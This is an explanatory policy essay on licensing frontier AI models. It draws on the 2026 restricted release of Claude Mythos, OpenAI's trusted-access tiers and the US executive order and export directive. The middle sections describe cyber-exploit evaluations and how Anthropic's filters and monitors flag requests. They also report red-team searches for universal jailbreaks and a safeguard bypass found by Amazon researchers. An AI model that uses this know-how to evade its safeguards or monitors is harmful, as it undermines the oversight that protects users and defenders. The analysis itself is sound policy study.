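# Licensing and Disclosure Rules for Frontier AI Models, and the Precedent of Restricted Release

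## What does it mean to license an AI model?

Licensing an AI model means that its developer may not train, use or release it without first getting permission from a public authority. Banks, airlines and power stations already operate under such rules. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for licensing the most powerful AI models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. American politics then moved away from the idea. It returned in 2026, when developers and later the US government held back a few models because of their capabilities, and legislators, companies and researchers began drafting rules for future cases.

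Few of those drafts are licences in the strict sense. Some would only make a developer publish a document, while others would let an official halt a release, and people use the word "licensing" loosely for most of that range.

The drafts mostly concern *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Which models qualify changes every few months. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, adds the condition that the model *could* have dangerous capabilities. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows what the model can do.

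A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to very large harm. The usual example is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Another is finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly did with thousands of flaws across major operating systems. Defenders also want this ability so they can find and patch the same flaws, which is a large part of why the policy question is hard.

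*Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Policy papers often misdescribe it as a rate "per second". Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above that threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Mythos was not among them, presumably because outsiders had no good estimate of its training compute.

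Training produces *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, as with Meta's Llama models. With a *hosted model*, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet through a chat website or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

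### From publication to permission

Rules on frontier models can be roughly ranked by strictness. The simplest way to tell the levels apart is by what happens to a model when someone fails to act.

| Rule | If the developer does nothing | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | The model comes out; the developer risks a penalty | The model comes out |
| Duty to notify an authority | The model comes out without the authority's knowledge; the developer risks a penalty | The model comes out |
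| Mandatory testing, no veto | The model comes out untested; the developer risks a penalty | The model comes out, whatever the tests found |
| Power to stop a release | The model comes out unless the authority steps in | The model comes out |
| Licence in advance | The model stays in | The model stays in |

American law on frontier AI mostly requires developers to publish information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and how it responds when it finds one. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so the frameworks can be weak.

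The most developed plan for notification is a national registry. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, what tests they ran and what they know about its risks. They would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. The registry is meant to show officials which models exist, on the theory that they can't regulate models they don't know about.

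Hadfield's plan also shows how easily a duty to notify the government can include a power to stop a release. She would penalise commercial buyers who use an unregistered model, much as the law penalises employers who fail to check a new hire's right to work. A developer that did not register could then not lawfully sell to businesses. If the government suspended a registration, every commercial buyer would have to stop using the model, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". How light a registration bill is therefore depends partly on what happens to unregistered models.

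Illinois requires outside evaluation as well as publication. New York and California dropped similar clauses from their bills, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The evaluation can't block a release, but a bad result documents the danger, and a company that releases the model anyway will have a harder time in court if something goes wrong.

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under such a blocking power, the burden is on the government to notice a model, judge it and act before its release or soon after.

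A licence moves that burden to the developer, who must show that the model meets the standard and then wait. Anderljung and colleagues describe this as preventive, unlike fines, which come after the fact. They thought a licence justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warned that requiring one for the models of 2023 could be excessive. China has the closest thing to a working example. Hadfield mentions a Chinese draft standard of 2024 under which a model must answer a set share of questions from an official question bank "correctly". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the Chinese system as a registration process that grew into a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The institute presents this as a warning to Washington, so its account may be slanted.

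A country can also end up with a licensing regime without passing a law. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models and stated that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. Within weeks, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the outcome a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, used the same label in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each received the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their newest models, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). If developers in practice wait for an answer,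 the bottom row of the table applies to them, regardless of the order's text.

### Who or what gets the licence

A government can license the developer, as it licenses a bank, without licensing its individual products, or it can license each model, as it approves each drug. The difference matters because AI companies revise their products every few weeks, and if each model needs a licence, every revision leads to a new application or a dispute over whether one is required.

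A government can also license the auditors. Hadfield developed this idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make a non-state group more likely to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Private firms would compete to turn that outcome into concrete tests, and each developer would choose one of these firms as its regulator. Developers may choose the most lenient firm, so Hadfield would have the government license the firms and keep checking that their methods achieve the outcome. That still requires officials who can tell a good test from a bad one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that earns a private body's certificate is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model.

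Finally, a government could license the user. The United States already requires most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins to register and undergo a security assessment. No equivalent exists for AI, but restricted release similarly limits access without a formal licence. Only selected organisations get the model, and the company or the government decides case by case which customers are trustworthy.

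### Where the gate can stand

A government can require a license before a developer trains a model, uses it internally, offers access to it through an API, or publishes its weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) builds its legal analysis of AI licensing around training, API access and the release of weights. It leaves out internal use, as does a good deal of legislation.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing in rules for training. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and later still they might need approval. The argument for regulating before training is that thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists. But the regulator cannot test a model before it exists, so it has to judge a forecast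 of what the model will be like.

A company can use a new model for its own research, security or finances months before any customer sees it, and a rule that takes effect on release does not cover that use. Outsiders have little evidence of it because internal deployment lacks the observable signals that external deployment produces, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. The same paper finds that some rules exempt research and development without defining where research ends and daily operational use begins. Even the EU's AI Act, which is much broader than any American law, does not make clear whether and how far it applies to models that stay inside the company, a question to which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) devotes a chapter.

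Access through a company's servers is the easiest point to control. Every request goes to the company's machines, so the company can check who is asking, refuse requests, watch for abuse, tighten safeguards overnight or switch the model off. Anthropic carried out a nearly complete recall this way in June 2026, when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company disabled them for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

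Publishing the weights ends all of this, because a downloaded copy runs on the holder's own hardware. The developer receives no requests, does not know who has the file and cannot update it, and the holder can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This can happen even when the release is limited. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first Llama model, only to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, Anderljung and colleagues report. This broke Meta's terms, but the terms could not undo the release. Hadfield's off-switch has the same problem. A hosted model's registration can be checked at every request, but a business running a downloaded copy in-house sends no requests to anyone, and she leaves open whether the law should require a check in that case.

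Governments keep some control after a model is published. The largest models need expensive hardware that most people can only rent, so a government could impose legal obligations on the companies that rent it out, and it can always prosecute misuse. Keeping a model hosted also does not contain its capabilities forever, because competitors can develop their own. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and by that December DeepMind had developed Gopher, which beat it on a wide range of tests. Restricting hosted access therefore delays the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the competitors are.

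### Models, uses or companies

Every rule also needs a trigger, the fact that determines whom it covers. The trigger can be a property of the model (usually training compute), how someone uses the model, or the size of the company that develops it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for basing the trigger on the company.

Critics of rules triggered by a model's properties have one very good example. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better results by spending more computation on each answer, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.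 Within months of the bill's drafting, training compute was already becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. If the law instead used dangerous capabilities as the trigger, a developer could avoid coverage by not looking for them. Some risks also come from how a company operates rather than from any model. For example, a company may guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff.

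Triggers based on use, by contrast, cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to things like jobs or loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Duties on users also don't help when a model deceives its user, who has no way to detect the problem.

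Their alternative is to regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Such companies are few and easy to identify, and start-ups would be exempt. The rules would cover everything a company does, including its internal use of models, and the law would not have to define when an updated model counts as a new one. The spending threshold only determines which companies are regulated, and the requirements could range from a few disclosures to supervision as close as a nuclear plant gets. If companies split themselves up to stay below the threshold, regulators can borrow from banking law, which already treats firms under common control as one.

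This argument is persuasive for disclosure and for internal use. It helps less with a licence to release, because such a licence must specify what may be released. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. That is workable for reports. But if those decisions required permission, a company's own view of what counts as "substantial" would determine whether it had to ask, and the dispute over what counts as a new model would become a dispute over what counts as a substantial gain. California's current law, SB 53, combines compute and revenue triggers. It applies to models above 10^26 FLOP whose developers had at least $500 million in revenue the year before.

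The two authors concede a larger gap. A spending threshold would miss dangerous capabilities that spread to cheap models from small firms, and they say they have no "very good answer" to this. They can imagine strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models, but they expect such limits to seriously restrict personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international coordination. In June 2026, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, a company his trigger would plainly cover, to build a policy team. He explained the move on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He expects the most consequential decisions to concern internal deployment, which happens before any public release and is therefore beyond the reach of rules triggered by release.

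## Why did developers restrict their own models in 2026?

Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Over the following weeks they found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, mostly without human help. On 7 April the company announced the model but did not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

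No law required Anthropic to restrict the model, and neither did the company's own safety framework. In the model's system card, the long test report that accompanies a major model, Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the framework, and it rates the catastrophic risks from the model as low overall. Anthropic held the model back because a model this good at finding flaws would help attackers as well as defenders, other developers would soon have something similar, and the people who maintain important software needed time to fix the flaws first.

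In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it did not know how people might misuse it. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls that worry reasonable for its time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. He regards the danger from Mythos as much more specific.

### What Anthropic found

The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an older model comes from a test on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic then tested whether its models could write exploits, or working code that takes advantage of those flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

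The benchmark's set-up makes the 181 exploits a little less dramatic. It had 250 trials and used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Almost all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could exploit four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

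In a broader test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects from roughly 7,000 starting points. Anthropic graded the worst crash in each case from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Anthropic also ran the model on real software to look for flaws nobody knew about, so it could not have memorised the answers. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million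 times. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a working exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. That last result probably matters most for the decision to withhold the model, because a shortage of skilled people is one of the limits on attacks.

The headline claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is harder to check because it relies on the model's own severity ratings. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them, and Carlini and colleagues extrapolate from that sample. In April more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details, and the researchers concede that this makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". They did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some of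 the withheld findings. Once the details come out, anyone can use these to confirm that Anthropic had those findings in April, but that would not confirm the total number of flaws.

Outside developers have since reported mixed results. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, who reported that a single release of the browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. In curl, which is very heavily audited, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the AI tools the maintainers already used.

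Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. Across about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, it estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, and nobody knows what older models would have found with the same budget. Epoch AI thinks the improvement in finding flaws was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

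### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

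This was an easy target compared with real networks. No defenders were monitoring it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk.

The institute later received a newer version of the same model, under the same product name, which got through the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed to solve a simulated industrial control system, but the newer one solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. A rule that requires only one test per named model would have missed this improvement.

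AISI measures the speed of progress by estimating how long human experts need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling period to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That change raised the estimated yearly increase from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

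The exact position of those two models is uncertain. Only six of the institute's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its ability. The 4.7-month figure for the earlier models is more robust, because leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### Project Glasswing

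Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in the open-source software they depend on. This included penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic covered the first $100 million of use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million they got back. Partners agreed to tell one another what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the bug reports.

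Anthropic's automated monitors sorted suspicious requests from these users into three groups: those with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm; risky work that has some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and ordinary work that could do harm, such as looking for flaws. The monitors alerted the company but did not block any requests, because blocking them would have stopped the defenders' work too. The arrangement's safety therefore depended largely on having chosen the right partners.

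According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations that met its entry requirements. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone was by June, because a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found, and the fix has to reach every machine that runs the software.

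### OpenAI checks the user

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. A week after the Mythos announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. Users prove their identity, mostly through an automated process, and the model then refuses fewer of their security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads like a reply to Glasswing, which OpenAI does not name.

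In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI were closer than that suggests. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for release to only a small set of companies. OpenAI did release its most permissive models first to a small, vetted group.

By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the three using a flaw that was already public. The standard version refused to write an exploit for it. The version for verified defenders wrote a demonstration but would not run it against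 a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber would do both. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. It was thus selling the capability to everyone and restricting which requests the model would carry out, whereas Anthropic in April had restricted access to the capability itself.

Daybreak, which OpenAI announced on 11 May, packages these models with a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes fixes. In August the company extended its partner programme, in which security firms and consultancies such as IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike use the restricted models on their clients' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the clients never get direct access. A hospital or town council that would never pass the vetting for the most permissive models can therefore still benefit from them, if it can pay a consultancy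 that has passed.

Anthropic later moved in the same direction. In October it opened a three-tier verification programme that security teams can apply to, and began transferring Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both have the same weights, but Anthropic put filters around Fable 5 and lifted them in some areas for Mythos 5.

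The cyber filter uses a small monitor that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which decides whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's services, a user whose request is blocked gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and a notice of the switch. Other filters cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Anthropic reported at launch that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they also caught harmless requests. For the time being, most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model.

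The safety of the public release depends heavily on these filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of the Firefox trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic was selling the public a filtered version of Mythos 5 nine weeks after it withheld the less capable Mythos Preview as too dangerous.

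In tests on a separate set of exploit-writing tasks, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though on average only after 27 turns of work. Outside hackers paid by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on any request, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic does not expect to prevent such tricks entirely and hopes to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

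A licensing threshold based on training compute or underlying abilities would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because they share both, even though one is far more dangerous if given to an unknown user. A licence would therefore also have to cover the safeguards and the customers. Splitting the two models this way also works only if they are hosted.

### Did it work without a law?

The first argument for letting developers decide on restrictions is that they can act quickly. Anthropic went from first internal use to a restricted programme in six weeks, when no American regulator had the power to demand one. Software makers got a head start, and the public got most of the model's benefits in June, once the filters were ready. OpenAI also built a comparable system without a legal order. Later in June, the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off both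 new models for everyone. Defenders of voluntary restraint can fairly point out that Anthropic's own arrangement was less disruptive than the directive.

But when one company restricts a model, its competitors can still release similar ones. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's simulated company network, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so Anthropic was still withholding some capability, though less than its April announcement implied. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because people can use them without anyone's approval. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June and the best open-weight model it had tested, trailed the frontier in cyber capability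 by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. With that lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

This weakens the case for voluntary restraint but does not make an equally strong case for a law, because GLM-5.2 comes from a Chinese company that an American licence would not bind either. Both approaches give defenders some extra months, and a law would mainly add restraint by American developers who would not otherwise wait.

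The objection about outside review seems to me the stronger one on the evidence, because it holds even if every developer behaves well.

AISI could test Mythos Preview only because Anthropic gave it access. An organisation that Anthropic turned away had no regulator to appeal to. Reports emerged that someone had gained unauthorised access to the model through an outside vendor. By late April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or described the failure, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a second-hand account from the advisory firm SingerLewak.

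The same discretion lets a company decide what counts as dangerous. Fable 5 also has a filter against requests that would help build frontier AI models. In the system card, Anthropic justifies the filter by the risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. That is a real concern, but those developers are also Anthropic's competitors. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had changed the filter and published a revised description of how it behaved, and no outside body had to approve either version.

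If Anthropic's written policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, as the company stated in its April footnote, the policy would also have allowed release, and Anthropic could decide differently next time without breaking any rule. The company does not claim that its own restraint is enough, and in the same system card it calls it "alarming" that the world is heading towards superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to keep the whole industry safe.

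## How did the US government come to decide who gets new models?

In late April 2026 Anthropic wanted to let about 70 more organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan, reportedly because of security concerns and a shortage of computing capacity (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The capacity concern was presumably that new users would compete with the federal agencies already testing the model. Anthropic replied that computing capacity was "not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about adding more organisations (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

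No order is known to have backed this objection. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations by early June, so the objection probably delayed it by a few weeks at most. But Anthropic, a private company, was now discussing its customer list with the White House, a month before the government invited it to do so in any official document.

The two sides were also on bad terms. Anthropic had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, and The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) describes that dispute as only just starting to heal. The government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries. This history makes it hard to tell how far a grudge, rather than a security judgement, explains what followed.

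### From an "FDA for AI" to a cancelled signing

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as "speculation", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A day later Kevin Hassett, head of the president's National Economic Council, said publicly that the White House was studying an order. He wanted future models to be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

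The FDA, the American drug regulator, keeps a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. Hassett was therefore describing a licence in the strict sense. The draft order that leaked about two weeks later was much weaker. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that most of it dealt with protecting the government's own networks. One section set up a voluntary review in which developers would give officials a model 90 days before its release.

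President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

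The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory. Ninety days was a long delay for this industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who counted six model releases in one recent three-month period, and they doubted that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had enough staff to test that many models. They still thought the delay was worthwhile. Without the order, they argued, the government would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case, and after a serious AI-enabled attack it would improvise harsher measures.

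### What the June order set up

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Section 3, which covers the review of new models, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments until 1 August to build two things.

One is a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The officials who run the tests must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. CAISI's parent body has only a consulting role in section 3, although CAISI had been running the government's tests with the companies. Officials share results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model came to the threshold, or why it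 crossed. The category covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

The other is a voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design together with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government then choose the *trusted partners* that get the model early. The stated purpose of this early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. A separate section requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get these models where appropriate, so the order is partly a plan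 for spreading access.

Under the Federal Register text, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports, such as an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), usually describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners then have the model to themselves, so the public waits for up to a month of government testing and then for a partner period of unknown length. The 90 days in the May draft apparently ran until the public release, judging by ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Trump cut the government's window by two-thirds, but the wait for ordinary customers may not have shrunk by nearly as much.

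The signed order kept the draft's licensing clause word for word. Under the clause, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Sacks praised the order on X and wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing body, as quoted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters.

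The order's no-licensing clause only stops officials from using section 3 as their authority to require a licence. It does not stop them from using another law, and section 5 expressly preserves the agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue under the no-licensing clause.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several gaps in the order. The order sets up a process for defining a covered frontier model but doesn't define one, and it provides no new money. If a major developer doesn't take part, the government may never see its model, and a developer that does may face probing questions about its training data and design. The order also has no provision for what happens if the government finds something alarming on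 day 29. Under its text, the developer could still release the model.

### The June directive

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. Its directive reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Sources told Axios that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

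American export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an employee in California shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague at the next desk, the law can treat that as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. This is why the ban reached people in the United States and led to a shutdown for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off.

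The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, who already knew the Mythos programme well because large American banks planned to use it. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the directive, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that older and weaker models, including competitors' models still on sale, could find the same software flaws.

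This account comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the directive. If it is right, the directive did little for security, because anyone who wanted that level of help could get it elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that every model has some narrow weakness of this kind, so recalling models for it would stop nearly all releases.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment when outside assessments show unacceptable risks. The company repeated that view in its statement but complained that this order had none of the transparency or fixed procedure it wanted. The courts would have to decide whether export law permits such an order.

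The government eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, was still under discussion with the government.

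*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes the three terms Lutnick named. Anthropic would look for and fix security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The third term matters most for what came later, because it committed Anthropic to working with the government on models that did not exist yet, although the dispute was over only two products.

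Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed, and the company presents it partly as a continuation of existing work. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, provide computing capacity for their tests, and report significant bypasses quickly. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter blocks ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine programming.

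In the 30 June letter, Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" for the export or deemed export of the Mythos or Fable models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So for 18 days, Anthropic had legally needed a licence before it could let a foreigner use either model. Because it could not separate foreigners from Americans, it in effect needed a licence to release the models to anyone.

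### GPT-5.6 and the list of names

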